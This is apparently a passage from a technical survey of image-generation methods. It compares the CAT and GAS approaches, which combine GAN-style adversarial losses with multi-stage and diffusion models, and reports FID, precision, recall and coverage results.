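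δ_k = ‖x_K − x_k‖ / ‖x_K‖

The disagreement between stages often exceeded 0.8 and tended to grow during training, so later stages were largely replacing the earlier images. CAT penalizes the squared difference between each stage's output and the final one, with less weight on the coarsest stages because many detailed images share the same rough structure. This penalty reduced the disagreement.

The finding suggests a risk in combining coarse and fine feedback, which can each be correct but point to different modes. It applies less directly to acGAN, whose discriminators all evaluate the same final image.

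CAT's best FID was 1.56, lower than the 1.72 of the best one-step diffusion-style model in the same comparison. A CAT generator about a quarter of the size, with 261 million parameters, still reached 1.93 when trained against the same discriminator. Models that take hundreds of steps reached FIDs as low as 1.13. Unlike GAT, CAT did not need a lower learning rate for its larger generators. Since the comparison uses only FID, it does not show whether CAT's coverage matches that of the diffusion models.

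### Adversarial losses in diffusion models

Diffusion models typically cover the data well but need many network evaluations per image, and using fewer steps degrades the samples. *GAS* (Oganov, Bykov and colleagues, 2025) trains a faster sampling procedure for an existing diffusion model while keeping the model's own weights frozen. Training adjusts only the step times and the coefficients that combine earlier results, a few dozen numbers in total for four steps.

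The basic version, GS, learns to reproduce the images that the slow procedure makes from the same noise. GAS adds R3GAN's paired loss with both penalties and uses R3GAN's discriminator architecture. For small images, the researchers started from a pretrained R3GAN discriminator, and the CIFAR-10 version of that network has 21.3 million parameters. On ImageNet at 256 × 256 with four network evaluations, the adversarial loss improved coverage without lowering precision:

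| Method | FID | Precision | Recall | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GS, no discriminator | 7.87 | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.90 |
| GAS, with discriminator | 5.38 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.97 |

With the same penalties but the ordinary GAN loss instead of the paired one, FID was 6.49. Both losses helped, but the paired loss helped more.

Oganov and colleagues measured precision, recall and coverage against images from the slow procedure rather than real photographs, so the gains show that GAS recovered more of the original model's variety. GAS could not have recovered modes that the diffusion model lacked. On CIFAR-10, where they compared the samples with real test images, adding the discriminator left coverage almost unchanged (0.963 without it and 0.961 with it) and improved FID from 4.41 to 4.05.

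Unlike an ordinary GAN, GAS also starts with a frozen diffusion model that already covers many modes. Its loss for copying the slow procedure ties each noise input to a particular image, which discourages the generator from moving all its samples to one mode. Under these conditions, a large discriminator improved FID on both datasets without meaningfully reducing coverage.
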